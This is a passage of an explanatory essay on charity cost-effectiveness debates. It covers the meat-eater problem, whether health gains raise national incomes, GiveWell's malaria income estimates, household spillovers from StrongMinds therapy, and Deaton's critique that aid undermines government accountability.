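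A third commenter pointed out that rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the problem. People who value friendship and knowledge as well as pleasure can still think that animal suffering is bad enough to outweigh these goods. Ordinary morality also lets people spend their money on their own children or on cancer research instead of malaria, so not giving to a health charity violates nobody's rights. But another participant asked why the reasoning should stop at donations, since it would also count against voting for product-safety laws that save lives.

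Evaluators can't easily ignore everything a survivor does later, since GiveWell already counts children's later earnings as a benefit of bed nets. A donor could still hold that a person's ordinary, blameless behaviour should never count against rescuing her, just as a doctor wouldn't decide whether to treat a patient based on her diet. On that view, the donor may choose to help animals instead, but shouldn't refuse to help a child because of what she will eat.

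### The money that animal charities don't get

Carl Shulman replied to Bogosian that anyone troubled by this problem should ask why they aren't already giving to animal charities. The saved child's diet may harm some animals, but the money spent saving the child could have helped far more of them.

Grilo estimated in 2024 that each dollar spent on campaigns for cage-free eggs does as much good as 4.59 years of healthy human life. GiveWell's cost of averting a young child's death in Nigeria was about $5,875, and the same money would be worth roughly 27,000 healthy years if spent on those campaigns. Grilo estimated that the child's diet over sixty years would do animals harm equal to 126 healthy years. On these figures, animals lose more than 200 times as much when the campaigns go unfunded as they do from what the child eats.

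Lower welfare ranges wouldn't change this comparison much, because they shrink both the harm from the child's diet and the benefit of the campaigns. A donor who gives animals a hundredth of the weight that Grilo did would still value the campaigns at 270 healthy years, against about 54 for saving the child, and would put the harm from her diet at about 1.3 years. Deducting that harm changes the choice between nets and the campaigns only for a donor who already valued the two within about 0.5% of each other. The estimate for the campaigns could be much too high, but it would have to be about 200 times too high before their benefit merely equalled the harm from the child's diet.

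Donors who want to save lives without adding to animal suffering could also give a small amount to animal campaigns. On Grilo's figures, offsetting sixty years of an average Nigerian's diet through campaigns for hens or for chickens raised for meat would cost between $27 and $75, about 1% of the cost of saving the child. Plant has two objections to offsetting. First, the campaigns help different animals from the ones the child will eat, and many philosophers deny that helping one victim makes up for harming another. Second, a strict consequentialist who thought saving the child was harmful would fund only the campaigns. Neither objection applies to a donor who thinks saving the child is good on balance and wants to help animals too.

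## Does better health make poor countries richer?

When fewer people die of malaria, more people share the same land, machines and jobs, so each may end up with less. But children who avoid malaria may learn more at school and produce more as adults. A country's income per person rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

Around 2001, many economists and health officials expected the economic gains from better health to easily outweigh any losses. Acemoglu and Johnson (2007), in *Disease and Development*, cite a claim by the economists Gallup and Sachs that wiping out malaria could raise growth in income per person in sub-Saharan Africa by as much as 2.6% a year. Over sixty years, that would make people more than four times as rich as they would otherwise have been. Some organizations still make milder claims. UNDP's *Why it is time to rewrite Africa's malaria story* says malaria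 slows growth by up to 1.3%. MSH's *New Analysis Highlights the Economic Cost of Malaria* (2025) warns that a malaria resurgence could cost Africa $83 billion in lost output by 2030.

Gallup and Sachs compared countries with more and less malaria. Countries with a lot of malaria tend to have other disadvantages, which may explain both their illness and their poverty.

### How more people can mean less for each

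Acemoglu and Johnson set out the problem with a standard model in which a country produces output from labour, capital (such as tools and buildings) and land. Let a, b and l be the shares of output that go to labour, capital and land. Suppose better health makes each worker g% more productive and the population p% larger. While the amount of capital stays the same, income per person changes by roughly

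a × g − (1 − a) × p

percent. In the long run people save, capital grows in line with output, and the change becomes

(a × g − l × p) / (1 − b)

If each share is one third and the population grows by 10% while workers become no more productive, income per person at first falls by about 7%. The loss shrinks to 5% once capital has caught up. Productivity would have to rise by 20% to prevent the initial loss and by 10% to prevent the lasting one. In an industrial country where land's share of income is close to zero, population growth has no lasting effect on income per person in this model, so better health can only help.

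### The health revolution of the 1940s

To measure how health affects income, researchers need a case where health improved for reasons unrelated to the economy. Acemoglu and Johnson used the wave of medical advances that began in the 1940s. Penicillin and streptomycin made pneumonia and tuberculosis treatable. DDT, a cheap insecticide, kept killing mosquitoes for months after it was sprayed on a wall. The new World Health Organization helped spread these methods, and life expectancy in some poor countries rose from about 40 years to over 60.

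A country's own success could still have affected how quickly it adopted the new drugs. So the researchers calculated how much each country stood to gain, whatever its government did. They took each country's 1940 death rates from 15 infectious diseases and assumed that each rate fell to zero everywhere once the worldwide breakthrough against that disease arrived. They call the result predicted mortality. It fell a lot in India and the Philippines, where these diseases killed many people, and hardly at all in Argentina or Australia.

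Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument. It lets them study only the part of the rise in life expectancy that came from outside the countries themselves. On average, predicted mortality fell by 470 deaths a year per 100,000 people. This accounts for about 10 of the 17 years of life expectancy that the 47 countries in the main sample gained between 1940 and 1980. The researchers also checked whether these countries were already on different paths, and found no clear relationship between predicted mortality and changes in life expectancy, population or income between 1900 and 1940.

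| Effect of a 1% rise in life expectancy | 1940–1980 | 1940–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | +1.7% | +2.0% |
| Total output | +0.3% | +0.4% |
| Income per person | −1.3% | −1.5% |

Population rose by more than 1% partly because more women survived to have children, and birth rates didn't fall enough to offset this. Total output barely grew, so income per person fell. The estimates for total output are imprecise, but the 95% range for income per person between 1940 and 1980 runs from about −2.4% to −0.2%, which excludes any gain.

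These losses are surprisingly large. Raising life expectancy from 40 to 60 years would leave income per person about 40% lower than it would otherwise be. With each share at one third, the short-run formula gives a loss of only 1.1% for each 1% rise in life expectancy, even if better health doesn't raise productivity at all. Acemoglu and Johnson call the small response of total output a potential puzzle.

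The study also provides little evidence about malaria in Africa. Its main sample contains no African countries because there are no reliable figures for their life expectancy in 1940. Between 1940 and 1960, annual deaths per 100,000 people fell by about 150 for tuberculosis and 146 for pneumonia, but by just under 20 for malaria. Acemoglu and Johnson warn that similar health gains today might not increase the population and could do more for incomes. They also stress that the health campaigns greatly benefited poor countries by letting people live longer, whatever the effect on incomes.

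### Were the healthier countries going to grow faster anyway?

Life expectancy rose most after 1940 in the countries where it had been lowest. Bloom, Canning and Fink (2013), in *Disease and Development Revisited*, argue that this explains the result. A healthy child in the 1930s could become a productive worker in the 1950s, so countries with good health in 1940 grew faster later. They also had less room to raise life expectancy. The countries with the largest health gains would therefore have grown the slowest even if those gains did no harm.

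Predicted mortality doesn't solve this problem, because it mostly measures how sick a country was in 1940. Its correlation with life expectancy in that year is −0.70. The correlation between life expectancy in 1940 and the later gain is even stronger, at −0.97, so almost no pairs of countries started equally healthy and then gained very different amounts. Once Bloom and colleagues controlled for initial life expectancy, predicted mortality barely predicted later gains. It scored 0.137 on the usual test of an instrument's strength, where economists normally look for at least 10.

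In a simpler analysis without the instrument, controlling for initial health changed the estimated effect of health gains from negative to positive. An extra year of life expectancy was associated with 5% to 15% more income per person after sixty years. Bloom and colleagues don't claim to have shown that better health caused the growth, and they think these figures may partly reflect education or other advantages of healthier countries.

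In a reply, also titled *Disease and Development*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2014) agreed that nobody could separate the two effects using life expectancy in 1940. They used life expectancy in 1900 instead, which is less closely tied to predicted mortality. The table shows the effect of a 1% rise in life expectancy on income per person, with standard errors in brackets.

| What the researchers allowed for | 1940–1980 | 1940–2000 |
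|---|---|---|
| Neither initial health nor initial income | −1.31% (0.46) | −1.39% (0.36) |
| Life expectancy in 1900 | −0.10% (0.42) | −0.93% (0.49) |
| Life expectancy in 1900 and income in 1940 | −0.27% (0.52) | −1.32% (0.63) |

They also tested the assumption that initial health helped later growth by as much as studies of individual workers could justify. After removing that benefit, they still found that gains in health went with lower income per person. The estimate for 1940–1980 would rise to zero only if the benefit were more than twice as large as their main estimate from those studies.

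None of the reply's estimates is positive, but they weaken the original finding for the first forty years. An estimate of −0.10% with a standard error of 0.42 has a 95% range from about −0.9% to +0.7%. Raising life expectancy from 40 to 60 years would increase income per person by about a third at the top of that range and reduce it by about 30% at the bottom. The historical evidence therefore doesn't settle whether better health makes countries richer or poorer. It does count against Gallup and Sachs's 2001 expectation that ending malaria alone would add 2.6% a year to growth, which would have nearly tripled incomes over those forty years.

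### What simulations predict

Other economists have estimated the national effect from studies of how health affects individuals. Acemoglu and Johnson's reply describes a simulation by Ashraf, Lester and Weil in which raising life expectancy from 40 to 60 years increases income per person by 15% after sixty years, or only about 0.2% a year. The gain is 25% if every benefit is set to the highest estimate from any study. The gain takes decades to appear because the population grows before the healthier children start work. The same team estimated that eradicating malaria in Zambia would increase income per person by only about 2%.

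Ashraf, Lester and Weil didn't model how parents respond to better health. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Malaria Eradication in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Kim, 2025) models how parents choose how many children to have and how long to keep them in school. When malaria becomes rarer, more children survive, which makes it easier to have a large family. But children also learn more from each year of school, which gives parents a reason to have fewer children and invest more in each.

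Kim set the strength of these responses using data from a campaign in Tanzania that began handing out nets in 2003. He compared regions where the campaign reduced malaria by different amounts. Children exposed to the campaign stayed in school 0.56 years longer on average, and women had 9.4% fewer births.

| Scenario in Kim's model | Change in income per person |
|---|---|
| Complete eradication, long run | +6.8% |
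| Vaccine that prevents 75% of infections, long run | +5.2% |
| The same vaccine, within one generation | +3.9% |
| The same vaccine, within one generation, if parents don't change how many children they have | +1.85% |
| Malaria stops killing children but still harms their learning, long run | −0.4% |

The last row shows the effect that worried Acemoglu and Johnson, but it is weak here. Almost all the benefit comes from preventing illness, and 74% of the gain in the first generation comes from children learning more in each year of school.

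About half of the gain in the first generation depends on parents having fewer children. This is doubtful, since Wilde and colleagues found that births rose at first when nets arrived in African countries. Kim's results have also changed a lot between versions. An earlier version, *How will a new malaria vaccine shape Africa’s economic future*, predicted that universal vaccination would raise income per person by 30% within sixty years, compared with 5.2% in the 2025 version. In March 2026, VoxDev, a site where economists summarise their research, described Kim's gains as five times larger than earlier estimates. If the comparison is still with Zambia's 2%, that implies about 10%. Even a 10% gain is only what an economy achieves in five years if income per person grows by 2% a year.

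### Do people earn more if they grow up without malaria?

Evaluators care about individual incomes as well as national ones. GiveWell relies on two 2010 studies of what happened to children after malaria campaigns. Hoyt Bleakley studied campaigns in the United States in the 1920s and in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico in the 1950s. David Cutler and colleagues studied India.

Bleakley compared people born in malarial areas with people born elsewhere in the same country. If childhood malaria lowers adult income, the income gap between the two groups should start to narrow among people born about 18 years before the eradication campaign, who avoided malaria only at the end of childhood. It should keep narrowing among those born later, who spent more of their childhood free of malaria, then stop changing among those born after the campaign. Bleakley found that people born in formerly malarial areas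 after eradication did earn more relative to the earlier generation.

In a passage of *Poor Economics* reproduced in *Malaria's lifelong economic impact* (2021), the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo report that a child who grows up free of malaria earns 50% more each year as an adult than one who catches it. The average gain across a malarial area is much smaller, because not everyone there would have been infected. Banerjee and Duflo also say the benefits are far smaller than Sachs had suggested.

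GiveWell had Roodman, who also wrote its review of births, check Bleakley's work. According to GiveWell's *Revisiting the evidence on malaria eradication in the Americas*, he registered his plan before working with the data, added newer censuses and tested whether the gap began to close when malaria eradication would have narrowed it. If the trend had been straight, a bend as sharp as the one he found would have appeared by chance less than 1% of the time in Brazil and Colombia, 7% of the time in Mexico and 39% of the time in the United States. The American South caught up with the rest of the country, but it started too early and continued for many decades, so something other than malaria control may have been responsible.

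Roodman broadly accepted the result for income in Latin America, but said the evidence was weaker than a large randomised trial might provide. The results for schooling and literacy were weaker, and in Mexico they initially moved in the wrong direction. The Indian study's abstract, which Blattman quotes, similarly reports modestly higher household consumption for men of working age but no extra schooling. Healthier children may learn more in the same number of years, as in Kim's model, or formerly malarial regions may have been catching up for some other reason.

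Africa also has a different main malaria parasite, which kills far more often. Brookings' *Having your cake and eating it too* points out that preventing these deaths could lower average earnings, because poor children are the most likely to die of malaria, and those who are saved will probably get less schooling and earn less. One African campaign had more encouraging results. *Malaria eradication and economic outcomes in sub-Saharan Africa* compares a district in south-western Uganda, where officials tried to eliminate malaria in 1959 and 1960, with a weighted mix of similar districts. People in the campaign district gained about half a year of schooling, and men became almost 40% more likely to have a paid job. But the campaign covered only one district, so anything else that happened there could have affected the result.

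### How GiveWell gets from these studies to 0.6%

GiveWell uses "development effects" to mean the higher adult income of people who were healthier as children. To apply the old studies to today's nets, GiveWell needs to know how much income rises for each case of malaria prevented, so its *Estimated long-run income effects from averting childhood malaria* divides the income gain in each study by the number of cases each child avoided.

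GiveWell puts the income gain from ending malaria in the worst-affected areas of the United States at 16%, the average of Bleakley's results for two measures of income (14% and 18%). Malaria killed up to 17.8 people per 10,000 in those areas each year, and about 0.5% of cases were fatal, which implies 36 cases a year per 100 people. GiveWell assumes that children under five catch malaria twice as often as the average person, which raises the figure for all children to 48 per 100. At that rate, each child would have had about seven cases by age 15.

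| Step | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in adult income or spending | 16% | 4.15% |
| Cases avoided per child each year | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Cases avoided per child over 15 years | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| Gain per case avoided | 2.2% | 2.0% |

The Indian figure of 4.15% is the middle of a range from 1.5% to 6.8%, for a campaign that reduces malaria by 10 cases a year per 100 people. GiveWell gives the American result a weight of 60% and the Indian one 40%, which produces 2.15% per case. It then takes off 70% because it doubts that the results would hold up if someone repeated the studies. It takes off another 10% because modern programmes prevent less malaria than the historical campaigns did:

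2.15% × 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 0.6%

The two studies agree less closely than the table implies. The Indian estimate ranges from 0.7% to 3.4% per case. The American result depends on a rough 1923 estimate of malaria's fatality rate. If the true rate was 1% instead of 0.5%, there were half as many cases, and the estimated damage per case doubles to 4.4%.

The 70% discount matters more than either study. In July 2023 GiveWell asked Rethink Priorities to look for better evidence. Rethink Priorities' *Research in Brief* reports serious limitations in all eight studies it reviewed. Neither of the two GiveWell used was randomised, and both relied on very imprecise data about where malaria was common. Rethink Priorities recommended adding a 2018 study by Mora-García, which would have raised GiveWell's figure from 1% to 1.1% per case. GiveWell instead lowered it to 0.6% after wider discussions, partly because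 the review had confirmed its doubts about the evidence.

Rethink Priorities also checked whether the original 1% was believable. If all the harm comes from severe malaria, each severe case would have to lower adult income by 37% for the average across all cases to be 1%. The researchers thought this sounded reasonable, but they had no data on how common severe malaria was and hadn't consulted medical experts. For an average of 0.6%, each severe case would have to lower income by about 22%.

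### How much depends on the malaria estimate

Development effects make up 20% to 32% of the benefits of GiveWell's top charities, compared with roughly 10% to 40% before the red teaming. GiveWell narrowed this range by starting from the malaria estimate for every programme, then adjusting for how that programme compares with preventing malaria. Its estimates of later income from vitamin A supplements and vaccinations now depend on the same two malaria studies.

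For nets in Uganda, where the share is 32%, removing development effects would lower the rating from 15.5x to 10.5x. Removing the 70% discount instead would raise it to about 27x. Both ratings are above the current bar of 6x. A programme that gets a third of its value from later income would fall below the bar without development effects if GiveWell now rates it between 6x and about 8.8x.

The ratings of all four top charities use the same malaria estimate, so an error in it moves them in the same direction. Removing development effects would change the order of two of these charities only if their ratings were within about 18% of each other. The estimate matters more when a donor compares them with a charity whose model includes no development effects, such as one that gives cash to adults.

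### Why individual gains may not add up

Bleakley and Cutler both compared groups of people within one country. If malaria control lowered wages or raised food prices across the whole country, that change affected both groups, so the difference between them doesn't include it. Some individual gains may also come from other people's losses. If employers in Uganda had a fixed number of jobs to offer, the healthier men who got them left fewer for everyone else.

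The formulas above show roughly how much this could matter. In Uganda, nets prevent about 220 childhood cases of malaria for every death they prevent. If each case prevented raises income by 0.6% for forty years, and we double the total to allow for sharing within the family, the gains per death prevented come to about 106 years of one person's average income. This assumes that each healthier worker earns more and nobody else is affected.

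When many workers become more productive at once, they share the same land, so output rises by less than their productivity. If labour, capital and land each earn a third of output, only half the gain remains in the long run. Each extra person also lowers everyone else's combined income by half an average income per year, or 30 years of income over a sixty-year life. The table compares this with an economy where land earns 10%, capital 30% and labour 60%.

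| Per death averted, in years of average income | Land earns a third | Land earns a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from healthier workers | 53 | 91 |
| Loss from sharing land with one more person | −30 | −9 |
| Net gain | 23 | 82 |
| Rating of Ugandan nets | 12x | 14x |

If capital never caught up with the larger population, nets would cause a small overall loss in the first economy and their rating would fall to about 10x. Counting averted births would make the loss smaller. Giving less weight to distant benefits would make the loss matter more, since the extra child needs food and schooling long before the healthier children start work.

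GiveWell's model counts the full gain to individuals but no loss from crowding, so it probably overstates the economic benefit of nets somewhat. Correcting for this wouldn't put nets below cash (3.3x in Rwanda), but it would affect some health programmes more than others. A programme that mainly prevents illness makes workers more productive without adding many people, so its estimated value would fall less than that of a programme that mainly prevents deaths. If GiveWell rated both at 12x, a donor who expected land to stay scarce should choose the one that prevents illness.

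## How much does a patient's household gain from psychotherapy?

Psychotherapy adds few people to the population, so it raises few questions about births, farmed animals or crowded land. Its main indirect effect is on the people who live with the patient. Estimates of that effect have fallen by more than two thirds since 2022, which has roughly halved the estimated value of the best-known charity in the field.

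The Happier Lives Institute, which recommends charities to donors, judges charities by how much they improve people's ratings of their own lives. It measures the improvement in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person, for one year. A woman whose rating rises from 4 to 5 for two years gains two WELLBYs.

The institute's top recommendations are two charities that train ordinary community workers to provide therapy. StrongMinds treats depression in groups, mainly in Uganda and Zambia, with six weekly sessions of 90 minutes. Friendship Bench offers individual counselling in Zimbabwe. A health worker helps each client choose a problem and plan how to solve it. Clients can have up to six sessions but attend 1.12 on average. The table gives the institute's November 2024 estimates, which include benefits to the household.

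| | Cost per person treated | WELLBYs per person treated | WELLBYs per $1,000 | Compared with GiveDirectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongMinds | $44.56 | 1.80 | 40 | 5.3 times |
| Friendship Bench | $16.50 | 0.80 | 49 | 6.4 times |

The last column compares each charity with GiveDirectly's actual cash programme, at 7.55 WELLBYs per $1,000, so these multiples aren't comparable with GiveWell's ratings.

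### How therapy could help the rest of the family

Living with a depressed person is hard, and low mood may spread. Happier Lives Institute's *Happiness for the whole family* (2022) cites an American study in which people with a depressed close contact were 93% more likely to be depressed. But relatives also share genes, bereavements and money troubles, which may explain much of that link.

Therapy can also change how patients treat their families. StrongMinds uses interpersonal therapy, which focuses on relationships. In *Exploring potential mental health spillover effects among caregivers and partners of youth*, researchers interviewed 20 people in Sierra Leone who lived with young participants in a similar programme. The interviewees described better behaviour and better relationships, and said that caring for the young person had become less of a burden.

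Patients may also earn more. Happier Lives Institute's *Why providing therapy for the world's poorest isn't as strange* cites a review in which therapy increased the number of days people worked by about 10%. But cash helps the family more directly. GiveDirectly's recipients in Kenya spent 56% of their money on improving their buildings, and everyone in a house benefits from a better roof. The institute therefore expected, before it looked for data, that cash would help households more than therapy.

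### The 2022 estimate

The household spillover ratio, s, is the benefit to each other household member as a share of the recipient's benefit. If the recipient gains B and lives with n other people, the household gains

B × (1 + s × n)

If each of five other household members gains 50% as much as the patient, the household gains 3.5 units of benefit for every unit the patient gains. About 71% of the total (2.5 out of 3.5) goes to people who did not attend therapy.

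Counting all these extra people nonetheless made therapy look worse relative to cash. The table gives the institute's 2022 inputs. The institute measured each benefit in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's scores vary, and multiplied it by the number of years the benefit lasts.

| | StrongMinds | GiveDirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's benefit | 1.69 | 1.05 |
| Other household members | 4.85 | 3.93 |
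| Household spillover ratio | 53% | 86% |
| Household's benefit as a multiple of the recipient's | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Cost per recipient | $170 | $1,221 |

For recipients alone, StrongMinds did 11.6 times as much good per dollar. Including households multiplied its benefit by 3.6 but multiplied the benefit of cash by 4.4, so its lead shrank to

11.6 × 3.57 / 4.38 = 9.5

The institute rounds these figures to 12 and 9 times.

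### Three studies of unusual families

The ratio for cash came from eight studies of six programmes, with about 36,000 participants, while the ratio for therapy came from three studies with 410.

| Study | Who received therapy | Whose wellbeing the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mutamba and colleagues, Uganda, 2018 | 73 carers of children with nodding syndrome, a disease that causes seizures | The sick child |
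| Swartz and colleagues, United States, 2008 | 26 depressed mothers of children with psychiatric illness | The ill child |
| Kemp and colleagues, Australia, 2009 | 12 children traumatised by car accidents | A parent |

On average, patients improved by 0.66 standard deviations and relatives by 0.35, which gives the ratio of 53%. The 95% range for relatives ran from −0.04 to 0.74, so they may have gained nothing. The Ugandan researchers also didn't assign carers to therapy at random. The institute argued that this would bias both effects similarly and so matter less for their ratio.

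In 2023 James Snowden, a former GiveWell researcher, published three objections. The Ugandan and American programmes were partly designed to help the children, whereas StrongMinds has no such focus. The researchers also measured only the relative most likely to benefit, and the institute applied the result to the whole household. In Uganda, if a family had several children with nodding syndrome, the carer chose the most affected child.

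His third objection was that the institute had recorded the Australian result backwards. On the questionnaire the institute used, parents of treated children had got worse relative to other parents. He didn't think therapy had harmed them, because the study was tiny and its other questionnaires gave conflicting results. Snowden guessed that the true ratio was between 5% and 25%, which would make StrongMinds 3 to 6 times as cost-effective as cash.

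The institute accepted the error. Correcting it lowered the ratio to 38% and StrongMinds' lead over cash to about 7.5 times. Joel McGuire, one of its researchers, found the other two objections reasonable. He thought studies tracking families over time pointed to a ratio of around 20%, but suspected such studies might give low ratios for any kind of event. His quick review of studies of unemployment suggested a ratio of 57%, well below the 86% the institute used for cash.

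If that suspicion is right, replacing only the therapy figure would understate therapy's lead over cash. With the other 2022 inputs unchanged, ratios of 20% for therapy and 86% for cash give StrongMinds a lead of 5.2 times. Lowering the cash ratio to 57% raises that lead to 7.1 times.

### From 53% to 16%

The institute has since revised its estimate for StrongMinds several times. The table follows the summary in the Happier Lives Institute's *Appendix to The wellbeing cost effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (2024), which also gives the costs.

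| Version | Cost per person treated | WELLBYs per $1,000 | Compared with cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, patients only | $170 | 26 | 12 times |
| 2022, households added | $170 | 62 | 8 times |
| 2023 | $63 | 30 | 4 times |
| August 2024 | $43 | 47 | 6 times |
| November 2024 | $45 | 40 | 5.3 times |

The institute originally reported 77 WELLBYs for 2022. The 62 in the table is about what remains after correcting the Australian result.

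For the November 2024 report, the Happier Lives Institute found six programmes with data on household members, but 83% of the observations came from one study in Ghana. It calculated the ratio in two ways. Averaging the two best studies, which covered spouses in Ghana and children of treated adults in a refugee camp, gave 12%. Estimating each relationship separately, such as parent to child or husband to wife, gave 21%, but this method also used studies without random assignment. The researchers were evenly split between the two methods, so they took the average, 16%, and rated the evidence as very low quality.

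They rejected one set of results from Sierra Leone as implausible. Treated young people hardly improved (0.02 standard deviations), while their household members improved by 0.86 on one measure. Taken literally, each household member gained 43 times as much as the patient. The results apparently come from the trial in *Improving outcomes for caregivers through treatment of young people affected by war*, which found that carers became less distressed. Carers may have benefited, but the ratio of their gain to the patient's is useless when the patient's gain is close to zero.

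Repeating the earlier calculation with a ratio of 16% and five other members gives

1 + 0.16 × 5 = 1.8

so about 44% of the benefit goes to the rest of the household, down from 71%. The institute's other figures imply that it now assumes about four other members, which lowers the household's total to 1.64 times the patient's benefit and the others' share to 39%.

The lower estimate of household benefit accounts for the whole fall from 77 to 40 WELLBYs per $1,000. The institute's estimate of the patient's own gain dropped by about 70%, from 3.7 WELLBYs to 1.1, but the cost of treatment fell by about 74%. Patients themselves now gain about 25 WELLBYs per $1,000, up from the 22 implied by the 2022 figures.

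The next table varies the ratio for therapy while keeping the patient's gain, the cost and the estimate for cash at their 2024 values. The institute's uncertainty range for the ratio was 0% to 50%.

| Ratio for therapy | Share of benefit outside the patient | WELLBYs per $1,000 | Compared with cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 25 | 3.3 times |
| 12% | 32% | 36 | 4.8 times |
| 16% | 39% | 40 | 5.3 times |
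| 21% | 46% | 45 | 6.0 times |
| 50% | 67% | 74 | 9.8 times |

StrongMinds stays ahead of cash transfers even if families gain nothing, but its ranking below Friendship Bench could change. The institute uses a ratio of 16% for both charities, though StrongMinds' group therapy about relationships might help families more than one Friendship Bench session about a practical problem. If the ratio were above roughly 24% for StrongMinds and still 16% for Friendship Bench, StrongMinds would move ahead.

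The ratio for cash matters about as much as the ratio for therapy. The institute apparently still assumes 86% for cash, because its current figure of 7.55 WELLBYs is exactly what its 2022 inputs give after a change in how it converts scores to WELLBYs. The 95% range around that ratio is 43% to 154%. StrongMinds' lead would be 8.7 times at the low end and 3.3 times at the high end. In the one study of GiveDirectly, recipients' partners gained 1.48 times as much as the recipients, which may be chance or may reflect whose name was on the payment. None of these figures includes the effects of cash on neighbouring households, which GiveWell now values highly.

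### GiveWell's assessment

In March 2023, GiveWell estimated that StrongMinds was about 25% as cost-effective as the grants GiveWell would make with additional money, though it considered anything from 5% to 80% possible. Its best guess was that StrongMinds produced 17 WELLBYs per $1,000, while the institute's estimate at the time was 77. The table shows where the two analyses differed.

| | Happier Lives Institute, 2022 | GiveWell, 2023 | Effect on the result |
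|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's benefit (standard deviations × years) | 1.69 | 0.69 | × 0.41 |
| Household's benefit as a multiple of the patient's | 3.6 | 1.6 | × 0.46 |
| Points of life satisfaction per standard deviation | 2.17 | 1.56 | × 0.72 |
| Cost per person treated | $170 | $105 | × 1.6 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 77 | 17 | × 0.22 |

About half of the gap comes from the household row. Changing only that row would lower 77 to about 35, and changing only the other three would lower it to about 37. GiveWell used a ratio of 15%, for much the same reasons as Snowden, and assumed slightly smaller households.

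GiveWell reduced the patient's benefit by 20% because patients may tell interviewers what they want to hear, 15% because journals favour positive results, and 25% because the therapy may be worse outside trials. It took off another 20% because it doubted that a few weeks of group therapy would help for as long as the institute assumed. GiveWell called most of these numbers subjective.

Accepting the institute's household estimate wouldn't have changed GiveWell's decision. It would have raised GiveWell's estimate from 17 WELLBYs to about 37, about half of the 70 that GiveWell expected from its other grants. GiveWell also checked the institute's figures against intuition. Treating 19 people was worth as much as preventing a young child's death under the institute's figures, compared with 137 people under GiveWell's own.

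The two organisations' estimates have since come much closer. GiveWell's 15% is almost the same as the institute's current 16%, and both organisations now put the total benefit per patient, household included, at 1.8 WELLBYs. The match is partly a coincidence, because they made different deductions. Still, because the totals match, updating GiveWell's cost from $105 to $45 would be enough to raise its estimate from 17 to about 40 WELLBYs per $1,000, the same as the institute's.

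GiveWell's bar has also fallen. Its figure of 70 WELLBYs was for grants at its earlier 10x bar, so a grant at the current 6x bar might produce about 42. On this rough calculation, StrongMinds would be close to qualifying, and a household ratio a few points higher or lower could determine whether it does. However, GiveWell made its assessment before seeing the results of a trial it was waiting for.

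### The trial by Baird and co-authors

Sarah Baird, Berk Ozler and co-authors ran the only randomised trial of StrongMinds' programme with published results. Their 2024 working paper found very small effects on adolescent girls in Uganda, according to the Happier Lives Institute. The institute puts the patient's total gain at 0.15 WELLBYs, or 0.19 after adjusting for differences between the trial and StrongMinds' usual work. If the institute relied on this trial alone, it would estimate that StrongMinds produces 6.95 WELLBYs per $1,000, slightly fewer than cash transfers.

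It gives the trial a weight of only 20%. The programme was a 2019 pilot run by a partner organisation, BRAC, with inexperienced young group leaders and too little supervision. In the treatment group, 44% of the girls never attended a session, compared with 4% of StrongMinds' usual clients. The pandemic also overlapped with the later surveys.

These are good reasons to expect better results from StrongMinds' own groups. But the trial is still relevant, because StrongMinds treats about a quarter of its clients through partners and 18% of its patients are adolescents. The other evidence, from trials of similar programmes and StrongMinds' own before-and-after surveys, implies about 48 WELLBYs per $1,000. Giving the trial half the weight would lower the overall estimate from 40 to about 28, or 3.7 times the figure for cash transfers. Cash transfers would have the higher estimate only if the trial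 got almost all the weight.

The trial also affects the estimated benefit to families, because the institute calculates that benefit as a share of the patient's. If a patient gains 0.19 WELLBYs and each relative gains 16% as much, four relatives gain only 0.12 between them.

### What study would settle the ratio?

Newer research has added little. In 2022 the institute hoped that a project in Sierra Leone led by Alethea Desrosiers would provide better data. Desrosiers, Noon and colleagues (2025), in *Can an Evidence-Based Mental Health Intervention Indirectly Benefit Caregivers and Peers*, surveyed 284 carers and 879 friends of young people who had or hadn't received therapy. They did so only once, after treatment, and compared how symptoms were related to one another, so the study doesn't show how much anyone gained.

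A better study would randomly offer StrongMinds' ordinary programme to some depressed adults and delay it for others. Before treatment, the researchers would choose one other household member at random, to avoid measuring only the person most likely to benefit. They would ask both people about their own life satisfaction and repeat the questions for at least two years. The institute currently has to assume that relatives' gains fade as quickly as patients' do, and the repeated answers would test this.

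The study would need to be large. Suppose patients improve by 0.5 standard deviations and the true ratio is 16%, so relatives improve by 0.08. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each group:

16 / 0.08² = 2,500

That means about 5,000 relatives in total, and more if people in the same therapy group or village have similar results. Estimating the ratio precisely enough to tell 12% from 21% would take an even larger sample. The American study had 47 mothers and their children.

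If a third group received cash, researchers could compare both ratios in the same kind of household. Adding the extra interviews to a trial that is already running should be fairly cheap, and the institute said in 2024 that a more relevant trial of StrongMinds was being prepared.

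## Does foreign aid weaken governments or their accountability to citizens?

A government that depends on taxes has to give people some reason to pay them. Angus Deaton, who won the 2015 Nobel Prize in economics, argues that foreign aid removes this pressure. If he is right, a charity that gives out bed nets could save children's lives and also help a bad government stay in power, and the political harm could last much longer than the nets.

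### The case against aid

Deaton argues in *The Great Escape* (2013) that governments struggle to collect taxes without the participation of the people who pay them, which gives taxpayers some control over their rulers. He calls the loss of this control one of the strongest arguments against large aid flows (quoted in Oxfam's *Why Angus Deaton is (mostly) wrong to attack aid for undermining politics*). Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Nobel Prize in Economics and the Dangers of Foreign Aid* quotes his conclusion that such flows "change local politics for the worse", but objects that he relies largely on anecdotes.

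In a 2015 reply to Peter Singer in *Boston Review*, Deaton extended the argument to donors who follow GiveWell's advice. He wrote that children die because governments neglect their health systems and because people distrust those governments, not for lack of a few thousand dollars. His main example was Rwanda. He accused its president, Paul Kagame, of "farming" children by letting more of them live in exchange for foreign support of his oppressive rule.

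Agnes Binagwaho, then Rwanda's health minister, replied to Deaton in *Angus Deaton's Cartoonish Moral Calculus* (Boston Review, 2015). She pointed out that all Rwandans had access to health insurance and that deaths in childbirth had fallen at an unprecedented rate. This is good evidence that Rwanda used aid well, but it doesn't refute Deaton, because a government can improve health care and still be repressive.

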